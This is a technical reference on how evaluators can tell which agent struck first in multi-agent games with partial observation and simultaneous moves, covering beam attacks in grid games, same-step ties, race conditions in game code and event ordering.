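# Who attacked first? Attributing the first hostile act when agents see only part of the scene and move at the same time

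## What it means to strike first, and what an agent can know about it

When agents in a shared environment fight, both the evaluators and the agents themselves need to know who attacked first. The agents may be programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated world, or language models playing a game for points. Evaluators use the answer to find out how an agent behaves when nobody has provoked it, and the agents use it to retaliate against the right target. The first attacker is hard to identify because each agent sees only part of the scene and all of them choose their actions at the same moment.

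In an invented example, three agents, Red, Blue and Green, gather fruit on a grid, and each keeps a store that the others can destroy. In step 4, Green destroys Blue's store while out of Blue's sight. Blue next sees the ruined store with Red standing beside it. In step 6, Blue destroys Red's store, and in step 8 Red, which had Blue in view the whole time, destroys what Blue has gathered since. Everything Blue has observed suggests that Red struck first, but in the episode log Green strikes first and Red strikes only after Blue does.

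A hostile act, or strike, is an action that harms or is meant to harm another agent. Retaliation is a hostile act that an agent commits because of an earlier one, and a first strike is a hostile act that is not retaliation. A bystander is an agent that suffers retaliation for something it did not do, as Red does at step 6.

### The game and its two records

The standard model of such a scene is the partially observable stochastic game, in which all agents act at once in each time step and each receives only its own observation. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, the paper that introduced a software library of multi-agent environments, write it as a tuple:

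⟨S, s₀, N, (Aᵢ), P, (Rᵢ), (Ωᵢ), (Oᵢ)⟩

S is the set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment, and s₀ is the initial state. There are N agents, and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. At each step, the agents' choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N), and the transition function P(s, a, s′) gives the probability that a changes state s to s′. Rᵢ is agent i's reward. Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive, and the observation function Oᵢ gives the probability of each.

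Definitions of Oᵢ differ in what it depends on, which matters for attribution. Terry and colleagues make it depend on the state and the agent's own action, so an agent learns of another's act only through its effects on the state, such as a ruined store, unless the designer has included the last actions in the state. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) makes it depend on the state and both players' actions, so an observation can include the attack itself. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) allows both definitions, so whether an observation includes the other agents' actions depends on the environment.

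Many environments give each agent an egocentric view, limited to a window centred on the agent. In *pursuit*, a chasing game that Terry and colleagues discuss, the window is 7 × 7 cells, so a pursuer sees three cells in each direction. In a game with weapons, an attack that reaches farther than the window, such as the beams in the first case below, can hit an agent from outside the agent's view.

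An episode therefore leaves two kinds of record. The evaluator's complete log contains the history, which is the sequence s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … of states and joint actions, along with the observations each agent received. A single agent's information state contains only what it has available when it chooses an action: its past observations and actions, or its memory of them. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) uses the full sequence of the agent's own actions and observations. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) allows any encoding of the information that the agent uses to decide, which suits agents that forget. Forgetting is common in practice. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello,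 2024), language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In some runs the prompt held only the last ten rounds, so a defection eleven rounds back was in the log but no longer in the model's information state.

Many histories can fit one information state. At step 6, for example, Blue's observations are the same whether Green or Red destroyed the store. An information set, as Kovařík and colleagues define it, is the collection of all histories that an agent cannot tell apart. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, a paper on networks of communicating processors, a processor knows a fact exactly if the fact holds at every point the processor cannot distinguish from the present one. By that strict standard, Blue does not know whether Red struck.

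The standard is even harder to meet if there may be unseen agents. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a preprint on whether an agent should strike another agent it has located, assumes that no agent can be certain it knows of all the others, and that an attack may already have happened undetected. Under those assumptions, damage alone never proves who caused it. A rule that required the victim to be certain would therefore classify nearly every response to an unwitnessed attack as a first strike.

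### Three labels for one strike

An evaluator can judge whether X's strike on Y was "first" by the log, by what X could have perceived, or by cause and effect. The names of the three labels below were coined for this reference.

- The log-order label calls the strike "first" if the complete log shows no earlier strike by Y on X. Blue's strike on Red is first, since Red had done nothing to Blue.
- The perception label calls it "first" if nothing in X's information state gave X adequate reason to believe that Y had struck before. Blue's strike is a response, provided that a ruined store with Red beside it was reason enough.
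- The counterfactual label calls a strike a response if it disappears when the evaluator removes the earlier strike and replays the episode. Suppose Blue only ever attacks after a loss. Without Green's act it goes on gathering, so its strike on Red is a response.

The perception label depends on what counts as "adequate reason", so the evaluator has to state a threshold θ. X's strike counts as a response if the probability that Y had already struck, given X's information state, is at least θ. In Blue's case, suppose that strikes are rare, that Red and Green are equally likely to strike when within reach of a target, that Red was certainly within reach, and that there was a 40% chance that Green was within reach and out of sight. The odds that Red struck rather than Green are then 1 to 0.4, so the probability that it was Red is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Blue's strike therefore counts as a response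 if θ is 0.6, but as a first strike if θ is 0.9.

The evaluator also has to state a prior, and should probably apply their own prior to the information the agent had. If the evaluator simply accepted the agent's beliefs, a policy that treated every neighbour as an attacker could never be judged to have struck first.

| Strike | Log-order label | Perception label | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|---|
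| Green on Blue, step 4 | first | first | first |
| Blue on Red, step 6 | first | response at θ = 0.6, first at θ = 0.9 | response |
| Red on Blue, step 8 | response | response | response |

The labels disagree only in the middle row, where Green harmed Blue and Blue struck Red. Blue's strike is rightly a response under the counterfactual label, because Green's attack caused it, even though the strike hit Red. Calling a strike a response explains what caused it but does not settle whether it was justified.

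The log-order label can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose Y strikes X once, early on, and X attacks Y a thousand steps later merely to take its fruit. Because Y struck earlier, the label does not identify X as the aggressor. A replay would catch this, because X would still attack with Y's strike removed. But a replay requires more than a log, since the evaluator needs a model of the environment and of the agents, and must run it again with the same random draws. Triantafyllou and colleagues formalize this procedure.

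The right value of θ depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Peysakhovich and Lerer face the same choice: their agent stops cooperating when its earned reward falls below a threshold, which they tune to balance false accusations against missed defections. Dam derives a threshold for the related question of what to do about an agent that has been located. The course that is best if no unseen agent acts is guaranteed to stay best in expectation, whatever else the agent believes, only while the probability of an unseen agent acting is below a bound. That bound is below one half for every course, unless the alternative is known to destroy the agent. In Dam's example of striking a known aggressor, it is about 0.445 over two later steps and 0.039 over two hundred. These figures can't be used for θ, because they concern action rather than blame and allow unseen agents to do anything,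 including rescue. But they do suggest that an agent should be slow to reason as if the neighbours it can see were the only ones there.

### First in the episode, or first within the pair

"Who started it?" can mean two things, even when everyone agrees on the log. A strike is first in the episode if nobody has struck anybody before it, and first within a pair if neither agent has struck the other before. Green's strike is first in both senses, while Blue's strike on Red is first only within the pair.

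With two players, the first strike within the pair is also the first strike of the episode, so "the first defection" needs no further definition in work on the prisoner's dilemma. Adding agents quickly increases the number of pairs, and each pair can have its own first strike. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes test scenarios for learning agents, including a territory game with nine players. Nine players form 36 pairs, so an episode can contain up to 36 pairwise first strikes but, barring ties, only one episode-wide first strike.

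Each reading gets some cases wrong. An opportunist that waits for its neighbours to fight and then attacks one of them is never first in the episode-wide sense. Agents can have an incentive to do this. In one of the territory scenarios, a lone visitor among eight aggressors often does best by invading after a battle. The pairwise sense counts the opportunist as striking first, but it also counts an agent that defends others by striking a bully that has never attacked it. The log-order label defined above is pairwise, so it has the same problem. The perception label can avoid it, because it depends on whether the target had already struck anyone, not only the agent now striking it.

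### What can be hidden

An agent's information state, and sometimes the evaluator's log, may not show who made a strike, the order of strikes, what harm they caused, or the intention behind them.

Blue knew it had been damaged but not who had attacked it, and it suspected the wrong agent. The same problem arises when a beam attack comes from outside the victim's field of view, and when one victim has several suspects and its retaliation falls on bystanders.

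The order of two strikes can be missing even when everything else about them is visible. When two agents choose to strike in the same time step, their strikes form a same-step tie. Neither strike can be a response to the other, because each agent chose before it could observe the other's move. The log may still list one first because, as Terry and colleagues point out, game code generally carries out actions one agent at a time. Order can also be lost when punishment relies on a mark or a record, since a mark can show that its bearer once struck without showing who had struck the bearer earlier. Replaying an episode without the earlier strike is one way to test whether the order in the log reflects any influence.

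A victim may not notice that it has been harmed. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, a player may not know how much reward it has received unless its observation includes that information. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's Fishery game, the agents live on opposite sides of a lake, and one can take young fish that would have matured on the other's side. The other agent's loss comes later, when those fish don't arrive.

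Intention is almost always hidden, even from the evaluator. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one misread move can make a cooperative player look like an aggressor. Peysakhovich and Lerer built a sharper example from the video game Pong. When one player scores, the opponent loses 2/p points with probability p, so the expected loss is 2 whatever p is. If p is 0.1, the opponent loses 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. They found that in short games of this risky kind, defectors could exploit an agent that judged its partner by its own losses. By the definition above, the scores that do no harm are hostile acts if the scorer wanted the opponent to lose, but not if it only wanted the point, and the log is the same in both cases. Language-model agents that attack each other raise this difficulty most directly, since they can also write down reasons, which are evidence of intention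 but don't prove it.

### What a wrong label does to an evaluation

Evaluations of aggression are usually meant to measure whether an agent would attack if left alone. A count of hostile acts can't measure this, because it includes both the attacks an agent starts and its responses to attacks by others. In one scenario of the territory game, a single aggressor joins eight residents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* reports that residents that can still defend themselves do much better than residents that divide the land just as fairly but have lost that ability. A score that penalised every strike would rank the residents that can't defend themselves as better behaved.

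Fontana and colleagues criticise earlier studies of language models for relying on how often a model cooperates, and they compute separate scores from the logged order of moves. "Nice" records whether a player avoided defecting first, "Retaliatory" how often it answered a provocation, and "Troublemaking" how often it defected unprovoked. Whether a defection counts as unprovoked is based only on the previous round, so it qualifies if the opponent has just cooperated or if it opens the game. The three models they tested (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all long superseded) tended not to defect first.

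Looking back only one round can make retaliation look unprovoked. Grim Trigger is a strategy that cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for good. If it plays 100 rounds against an opponent that defects only in round 10, it responds in round 11 and defects in the remaining 89 rounds, each time after the opponent has cooperated. The troublemaking score counts all 89 of those defections as unprovoked. Under the counterfactual label, all 89 are responses, because none would occur without the defection in round 10. A reader who saw only the troublemaking score would take Grim Trigger for an aggressor, though it never attacks first. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) likewise counts a defection as retaliation only in the round immediately after the opponent's, so it misses later responses, which are normal in games where harm takes time to show.

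Other evaluations label actions by type and ignore their order. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares human experts with language models in a wargame about a naval confrontation with China, subtracts the number of de-escalatory choices from the number of aggressive ones and divides by the total number of choices. The paper describes the classification of choices as subjective and uses the score only to compare players. It counts "Hold fire unless fired upon" as de-escalatory. That is reasonable for a crew that can tell when it has been fired on, but a player that took every unexplained bang for an attack would get the same credit, even though it would be the one to open fire.

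## Beam attacks from outside the field of view

In many grid games, an agent can fire a short beam that freezes or removes whoever it hits, and the victim does not always see who fired. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early example, Gathering, to study when learning agents attack each other. Two agents compete for apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Two beam hits remove a player for a set number of steps. Hits carry no reward or penalty, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other player is gone.

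Leibo and colleagues measured how aggressive a learned policy was by dividing the number of an agent's beam actions by the time both players were in the game. After 40 million training steps, this rate was higher when apples were scarcer or removed players stayed out longer. The rate does not account for whether a beam hit anyone or who fired first. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), a follow-up on the same game, also treats frequent tagging of the rival as a sign of a defecting policy.

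The beam also appears in several games of Melting Pot, the test suite with the territory scenarios described earlier. Each scenario combines a game with a "background population" of agents trained in advance, and evaluators place the agents they want to test, the focal players, among them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version of the suite, which has over 50 games and over 250 scenarios. The effect of a hit depends on the game. In Clean Up, one hit removes a player for 50 steps. In the Territory games, a second hit removes a player for good and frees all the land that player had claimed. In Hidden Agenda, only the impostor has a freezing beam, and if the impostor fires in view of a player the beam doesn't freeze, everyone votes on whom to expel.

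Some background populations are prone to zapping by design. In Commons Harvest: Open, a patch of apples dies if players strip it bare, and five focal players are joined by two visitors that strip patches. In one scenario, the visitors trained alongside agents that earned extra reward for zapping, and they are quick to zap anyone nearby. In another, the visitors lost reward for every zap during training and never fire. In both scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the focal players zap the visitors whenever they come too close to a patch. If the log records only beams, every such zap at visitors that never fire is a first strike under the log-order label. An evaluator could also count stripping a patch as a hostile act, since it harms everyone who feeds there, and some of the zaps would then be retaliation. But zapping a visitor that has only approached would still be a first strike,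 even though the focal players may need to do it to score well.

### What the victim can see

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, describe the agents' field of view and beam in enough detail to work out who can hit whom unseen. Their two Melting Pot games are a variant of Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game. Each agent sees 9 cells ahead, 1 behind and 5 to each side. The beam reaches three cells forward and is three columns wide. The middle column starts in the cell in front of the shooter, and the side columns start in the cells beside the shooter. An agent in the beam's path blocks it.

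An attacker two cells behind its victim and facing the same way is therefore within range but out of sight. If each column of the beam is three cells long, an attacker can hit a given victim from 36 combinations of position and direction. The victim can't see the attacker in four of them. In three of these, the attacker is two rows behind the victim, in the same column or a neighbouring one, and in the fourth it is three cells directly behind. So if an agent is hit when no one it can see is in a position to fire, it can infer that the shot came from one of these four cells.

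The blind spot in Gathering was larger. Leibo and colleagues gave their agents a window that extended 15 cells ahead and 10 to each side but not behind, so an agent could not see an attacker behind it, even in the next cell.

In the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, the first hit deducts no points. It freezes the victim for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark, which fades after 50 steps without another hit. A second hit before the mark fades takes 10 points from the victim and removes it for 25 steps. A berry in Allelopathic Harvest, by comparison, is worth 1 or 2 points.

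The hit that lowers the victim's score may therefore come from someone other than the first attacker. Suppose A hits B at step 0 and a fourth agent, D, hits B at step 30. Only the second hit lowers B's score, so anyone who looks for the aggressor when the score drops will find D and overlook A. This can't happen in HarvestPatch, the apple game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021). Its beam is also three cells wide and three long, but every hit removes its victim for 50 steps and none carries a penalty, so the first hit does as much damage as any later one.

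The freeze also makes the second hit easy to land. In Allelopathic Harvest, as Agapiou and colleagues describe it, a player must wait four steps between zaps. An attacker that stays in place can fire again at step 5, while its victim still cannot move, and has five chances before the freeze ends.

### A mistaken reply, step by step

In this invented episode, A, B and C all face north, and none of them has fired yet. A and C stand two rows south of B, A one column to the west and C one column to the east. Either A or C could hit B with a side column of its beam, and B can't see either of them.

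A fires and then walks ten cells west along its row, far enough to stay out of view when B turns. C stays where it is. As soon as B can move, B turns round, sees C facing it and fires at C. C fires back once its freeze is over.

| Step | What happens | Probability, on B's evidence, that C had struck it | Log-order label | Perception label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hits B, which freezes and carries a mark | – | first | first |
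| 1–25 | A walks away; C does nothing | – | – | – |
| 26–27 | B turns round and sees C facing it | 0.76 | – | – |
| 28 | B hits C, which freezes and carries a mark | 0.76 | first | response at θ = 0.6, first at θ = 0.9 |
| 50 | B's mark fades | – | – | – |
| 54 | C hits B | – | response | response |

B's strike at step 28 is a first strike under the log-order label, since C had done nothing to B. For the perception label, an evaluator can work out the probability that C was the shooter on the same assumptions as for Blue's suspicion of Red. Let q be the probability that C was already in its place at step 0, and m the expected number of other players who were in a hidden firing position at that moment. Then

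P(C fired) = q / (q + m)

Allelopathic Harvest has 16 players on a map of 29 × 30 = 870 cells. If the 14 players other than B and C are spread evenly over the map, each has a 4/869 chance of standing in one of the four hidden cells and a 1/4 chance of facing the right way, so m = 14 × 4/869 × 1/4 = 14/869, or about 0.016. If q is 0.5, the probability that C fired is about 0.97, so B would have good reason to suspect C.

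But C did not hit B during the freeze, which counts in C's favour, because an attacker that stayed in range could have hit B again and made it lose 10 points. Suppose nine in ten attackers that stayed would have done this. Then only a tenth of q, or 0.05, is left to set against m, which does not change because an attacker that had walked off would not have fired again. The probability falls to 0.76, the figure in the table, which lies between the two thresholds.

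The result also depends on crowding. Players are unlikely to be spread evenly, because they gather where there are berries. If players were ten times as dense around B as on the rest of the map, m would be 0.16 and the probability only 0.24, which would make B's strike a first strike at either threshold, even though the log is the same as in the earlier cases. Both q and the nine-in-ten figure are guesses, and an evaluator would have to estimate them from how the agents behave.

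C is a bystander and knows more than B. A was two columns to C's left when A fired, well within C's view, so C saw that B retaliated against the wrong agent. C's own strike is still a response under both labels, because B hit C and C saw it happen.

### Checking the episode against the rules

The scene leaves an empty column between A and C so that A's beam misses C. Under the rules of Vinitsky and colleagues, the side columns of the beam start in the cells beside the shooter. If A and C stood side by side, A's shot would hit C as well as B, and C would then have a grievance of its own against A.

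The freezes determine how many points the agents lose. B can't act until step 26, needs two quarter-turns to face south, and fires at step 28. C can't act until step 54. By then B's mark has faded, so C's reply freezes B again, but B loses no points.

Nobody loses points in this episode. If B had fired again at step 33, as soon as the four-step wait ended, C would still have been unable to move, and it would have lost 10 points and left the game for 25 steps. C would then have been the only agent with a penalty, although it had attacked nobody, and an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have detected A's attack.

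A more serious difficulty is that the beam may reveal who fired it. The game draws the beam as a yellow patch on the map, and Vinitsky and colleagues do not specify whether the victim's own image includes it. If it does, B can tell whether A or C fired. A's beam covers B's column and the two columns to the west, whereas C's would have covered B's column and the two to the east. B sees its own row and the row behind it, and the yellow would appear there only on the west side. An agent that understood this would put the probability that C fired close to zero, and its strike on C would be a first strike at any reasonable θ.

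B would also have to remember the yellow patch throughout the freeze. Its policy contains a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next, but only experiments can show whether training teaches it to keep this detail. B can also make the mistake after seeing the beam, if C arrives late. Suppose C is elsewhere at step 0 and walks into the cell that A has left while B is unable to turn. The beam that B remembers then points to the cell where C is standing.

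B might also learn the shooter's identity from a public record. In the formal model of Vinitsky and colleagues, every agent receives a report of who zapped whom and what the shooter saw beforehand. But the agents use these reports only to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would zap an agent in a given scene. The policy chooses actions using only its own past observations and actions and the classifier's yes-or-no prediction. By Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition, the report is therefore not part of B's information state, and B's mistake remains possible. An evaluator who included the report would have to treat B as knowing that A had fired, and so call B's strike a first strike.

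### What a beam count can and cannot show

In the episode above, A, B and C each fire once, so they score as equally aggressive on a total beam count, although only A attacked unprovoked.

The same thing happens in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues report that when two defecting policies meet, they typically take turns tagging each other, and each gets some time alone with the apples. Unless their first hits land on the same step, only one player struck first, but both end up with a high beam rate. The paper distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed for all the apples and fear of a rival that defects, but the beam rate combines them.

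The count also includes shots that hit nobody. One illustration in the paper shows a player firing its beam at the spot where apples grow back while its rival approaches from the south. The player may be trying to hit the rival, trying to keep it off the apples, or wasting a shot, but the count goes up by one in each case.

Some shots during training are accidental. The agents in Gathering explored by choosing random actions on a share of steps that fell from 100% to 10%. At 10%, with eight possible actions, an agent that never fires on purpose still fires once every 80 steps on average, or about 12 times in a 1,000-step episode. A random shot that hits someone is a hostile act, because it does harm, and the victim cannot know it was accidental.

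A low count doesn't prove restraint either. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger neural networks fired more, which they attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival. Aiming requires much more attention to the other player than collecting apples does, so an agent may fire rarely because it has not learned to aim. They also found that agents that learned from a larger store of past experience fired less, and suggest that these agents had become better at dodging.

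The measure is reasonable for the question Leibo and colleagues were asking. They wanted to know which conditions produce fighting, and they regard cooperation as a property of a whole policy, not of single actions. When the same learning method produces more beam use as apples become scarce, it hardly matters which player fired first. An agent with a count of zero can't have struck first with its beam, but a higher count doesn't show whether an agent did.

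Vinitsky and colleagues provide good evidence that an evaluator who only counts zaps can miss important changes in behavior. Their agents received a small reward for zapping where the classifier predicted that the group would zap, and a penalty for zapping where it did not. Groups of these agents earned more than groups without the classifier. But the total number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in the Clean Up variant, which an evaluator with only the totals would have seen as more aggression. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the groups did better because the agents changed how they used their zaps.

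They also broke the zaps down by the colour of the target. An agent takes on the colour of what it last planted or cleaned, and tends to turn grey if it only eats, so the breakdown shows whether free riders were more likely to be zapped than agents that planted or cleaned. This comes closer to separating provoked zaps from unprovoked ones, but the only provocation it covers is free riding, and it doesn't show who fired first. The training data have a similar gap. Every zap is labelled as disapproval of its target, even though, as the paper says, agents also zap each other to compete for food. If A attacked B without provocation, the data would show A punishing B.

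Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the focal players, which doesn't measure aggression. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* proposes the reward of the background players as a secondary measure, to show whether the focal players harm others. This measure wouldn't show whether the harm was a response to anything.

One of the suite's scenarios could nevertheless be used to measure unprovoked attacks. It puts a single focal player in Territory: Inside Out with four players that do nothing. Because those four never attack, every hit the focal player lands on them is a first strike under all three labels. An evaluator would only have to count those hits and leave out shots at walls. The existing scores would not reflect these hits, because the idle players claim no land and earn nothing whether or not they are attacked. The test is limited,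 though, because an agent with no reason to attack idle neighbours might still attack a rival that holds land worth taking.

More recent work has not necessarily solved the problem. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs that play Gathering with ten agents. It measured "peace" as the average number of agents in play at each step. A removal lasts 25 steps in an episode of 1,000, so each one lowers the score by 0.025, and a score of 9.5 out of 10 means 20 removals. The score is the same whether one agent was responsible for all 20 or the agents took turns, and a single hit, which doesn't remove anyone, leaves it unchanged. The prompt describes the measure to the language models as counting agents "not involved in attack beam conflicts", but the formula counts an attacker that nobody hits back as fully at peace. A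 limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that counts provoked and unprovoked zaps separately, though such studies may exist.

The programs in Gallego's study can read every agent's position, direction and number of hits taken, anywhere on the map, but not who landed those hits. Each program also has to choose its action from the current state of the game alone, so it has no record of who started a fight.

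An evaluator can, however, read the programs. When the language models received only the average reward as feedback, one of them wrote combat rules that do not depend on whether the target has ever fired. An agent should fire if it can remove a rival straight ahead, turn if one quarter-turn would allow this, chase a rival within eight cells that has already taken a hit, and fire on any rival within two cells. When the feedback also included peace and other social measures, the program that Gallego prints for comparison divided the map into territories and never fired. The average number of apples collected per step barely differed between the two kinds of feedback, at 4.58 and 4.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All ten agents run the same program, so if one fires more often than another, the difference comes from where it was standing.

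## Two strikes in the same time step

When two agents fire at each other in the same time step, the result can look like a one-sided attack. The game program may process one shot first, and if that shot disables its target, only one attack will seem to have happened.

Such programs usually run a step in two stages. They show every agent its view of the same state and collect an action from each, then apply the actions one at a time, changing the state as they go. Terry and colleagues give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who both try to step into the same square. Alice comes first in the program's list, so she gets the square, and Bob's observation is out of date by the time the program reaches his move. Terry and colleagues call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the internal order in which the program handles the actions.

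The same mistake is possible in current software. In RLlib, a library for training agents, agents that act simultaneously each receive an observation and return an action at every time step, as Ray's *Multi-agent environments* explains. Each game's code must then resolve any conflicts between those actions, and the obvious way is to loop through them one agent at a time. In *Adding priority to MARL*, a thread on Ray's user forum, a programmer noticed that such a loop always favours agent 0 when two agents want the same cell.

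### The Cleanup bug

Terry and colleagues describe a race condition in an open-source version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a river so that apples will grow. An agent cleans by firing a beam up to five tiles long. The beam passes over clean tiles and stops at the first dirty one, which it cleans. The program carried out the agents' actions in the same order every turn.

In their example, two agents fire cleaning beams in the same step at a river with two dirty tiles, one near and one far. Agent 1's beam cleans the near tile. Agent 2's beam then passes over that tile and cleans the far one. If the agents swap numbers but keep their positions and actions, the agent with both tiles in its line fires first. Its beam stops at the near tile, and the far tile stays dirty. So the same actions from the same positions clean either two tiles or one, depending only on which agent is number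 1.

The bug went unnoticed for years. The programmers had dealt with another kind of conflict, breaking ties at random when two agents tried to enter the same cell, but they missed this one. The beams harm nobody, so the bug didn't cause an agent to be wrongly identified as the aggressor, but it would in a program that handled weapons the same way. Researchers can test any environment for this problem by submitting the same joint action twice from the same state, swapping the agents' numbers the second time while holding the random draws fixed, and checking whether the outcome changes.

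### Two agents that fire at each other

Suppose agents 1 and 2 face each other within range, and no agent has fired yet. Both choose to fire in step 10. A hit disables its target for five steps, and the program cancels any action that a disabled agent has already chosen.

| How the program resolves step 10 | Actions chosen | Hits in the log | Who can act in step 11 | Apparent first striker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
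| Agent 1, then agent 2 | both fire | 1 hits 2 | agent 1 | agent 1 alone |
| Agent 2, then agent 1 | both fire | 2 hits 1 | agent 2 | agent 2 alone |
| Both together | both fire | 1 hits 2, 2 hits 1 | neither | both |

The second column is the same in every row, so a log that keeps the joint action, like the history defined at the start of this reference, preserves the tie, and both shots get the log-order label "first". One agent appears to be the sole aggressor when the evaluator works from a list of hits. A programmer who logs an entry whenever a beam lands will produce such a list without meaning to hide anything.

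Over many episodes, a fixed processing order can make identical agents look different. Suppose both agents run the same policy, never miss, and play 100 episodes. In 40 of them they open fire in the same step, and in the other 60 each agent opens fire alone 30 times. Each agent therefore strikes first, alone or tied, in 70 episodes. If the program always handles agent 1 first, the list of hits shows 70 first strikes by agent 1 and 30 by agent 2. An evaluator would conclude that agent 1 is more than twice as aggressive as agent 2.

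### What a strike can answer

A strike can only be retaliation for something that could have reached the agent before it chose. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, write the observation at step t as depending on the state at step t and the joint action at step t−1. The actions of step t itself play no part in it, so the earliest observation that can carry any trace of a strike made at step u is the one at step u+1. If observations arrive d steps late, the trace comes at step u+1+d. A strike at step t can therefore answer a strike at step u only if

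u ≤ t − 1 − d

Under the lag rule, if observations arrive without delay, a strike at step t can respond only to what was observable by the end of step t−1. So neither of two strikes in the same step can be a response to the other.

With a delay, strikes in different steps can also be unrelated. If d is 2, a shot at step 12 can answer only shots made by step 9, so it can't be retaliation for a shot at step 10. Under the log-order label, it would still count as a response to that shot. An evaluator who looks for ties only within single steps will miss such cases.

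The rule gives the minimum lag, and the real lag is often longer. In the beam episode of the previous section, A hit B at step 0, but the freeze kept B from acting until step 26. An agent that commits to a plan also reacts later than the minimum. If it fixes its moves for steps 20 to 24 at the start of step 20, its shot at step 24 can be a response only to what it could observe by the end of step 19. A strike that passes the test isn't necessarily retaliation.

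### Events that have no order

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in networks of machines that exchange messages. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation between events, "happened before", without using clock time. Event a happened before event b in three cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes earlier in it
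- a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt
- a happened before some third event that happened before b

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. As Lamport explains, a happened before b exactly when a could have influenced b, so events are concurrent when neither could have influenced the other. "Happened before" is only a partial order because it leaves concurrent events unordered.

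This applies to a game if we treat each agent and the game program as processes, with actions as messages to the program and observations as messages back. Agent 1's choice at step 10 can affect agent 2 only through the observation for step 11, so it happened before agent 2's choice at step 11 but is concurrent with agent 2's choice at step 10.

The program handles the two shots one after the other, since both are handled inside one process. A log written inside the loop accurately records when the program handled each shot, but it doesn't show which agent chose first, because neither did.

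Networks often need a complete order anyway, for example to decide which of several machines may use a shared resource. Lamport builds one by numbering the events and breaking ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. The events determine only the partial order, so other numberings would give other complete orders. A game program that always handles agent 1 first also breaks ties arbitrarily. This is a sensible way to decide which agent gets the last apple, but the resulting order isn't evidence of which agent started a fight.

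The order in which a program receives messages can reverse cause and effect. In one of Lamport's examples, a machine sends a request to a scheduler and then a message to a second machine. When the second machine gets the message, it sends its own request, which reaches the scheduler first. In another, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters a request on a different computer. The friend's request may receive the earlier timestamp because the system has no record of the call. The lag rule has the same weakness because it assumes that agents learn of an attack only through their observations. If agents can also send each other messages outside the game, the evaluator has to log those messages before using the rule.

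### Order in a game tree

Game theorists can represent simultaneous moves in an extensive-form game, even though its moves come one at a time. Such a game is a tree in which every path from the root is a possible sequence of moves. For the shoot-out, we can put agent 1's choice at the root and agent 2's choice below it. Agent 2 then has two positions, one after agent 1 fires and one after it holds fire. Placing both in a single information set makes agent 2 choose without knowing what agent 1 did. Putting agent 2 at the root instead gives an equivalent game, because neither agent can make use of the order in the tree.

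Keeping that order secret can be hard when the game is played in real time. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) analyses a game in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she was first and wins 1 if she is right. She cannot tell from her information set, so she should win half the time. But if the organiser asks one player at time 1 and the other at time 2, a player with a clock will always guess correctly.

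No timetable can fully prevent the time of the question from revealing something about who goes first. If it revealed nothing, each player's average time would be the same whether she went first or second. But player 1's average time must be at least one unit before player 2's when the coin favours player 1, and at least one unit after it when the coin favours player 2, which is impossible if neither average changes.

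Jakobsen and colleagues test for such problems by merging each information set into a single point and keeping the arrows that show which decision can follow which. A game has an exact timing if and only if these arrows form no loop. The shoot-out has an exact timing when agent 1 is always at the root, because the only arrow between the two agents runs from agent 1 to agent 2. When the order is random, arrows run both ways and form a loop, so the game has no exact timing.

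Randomising the moment of the first question helps hide which player is asked first, but it takes time. The organiser draws a number i from 1 to N−1, asks one player at time i and asks the other at time i+1. With probability (N−3)/(N−1), neither player learns anything about the order from the clock. For N = 101 that probability is 98%, so hiding the order of one exchange this reliably takes about a hundred time units. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that every game can be timed approximately using a method of this kind, but that some games would take impossibly long.

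### Recording, resolving or shuffling the tie

An evaluator who has the joint actions can record a tie and attribute a first strike to each agent, provided neither had struck the other before. This requires no change to the game and works on old logs. It corrects the blame but doesn't change what happens in the game. In the example with agent 1 handled first, agent 1 still has five steps to gather fruit while agent 2 can do nothing. A learning agent that always plays as agent 1 will get more reward from firing than one that plays as agent 2, and it may learn to fire more.

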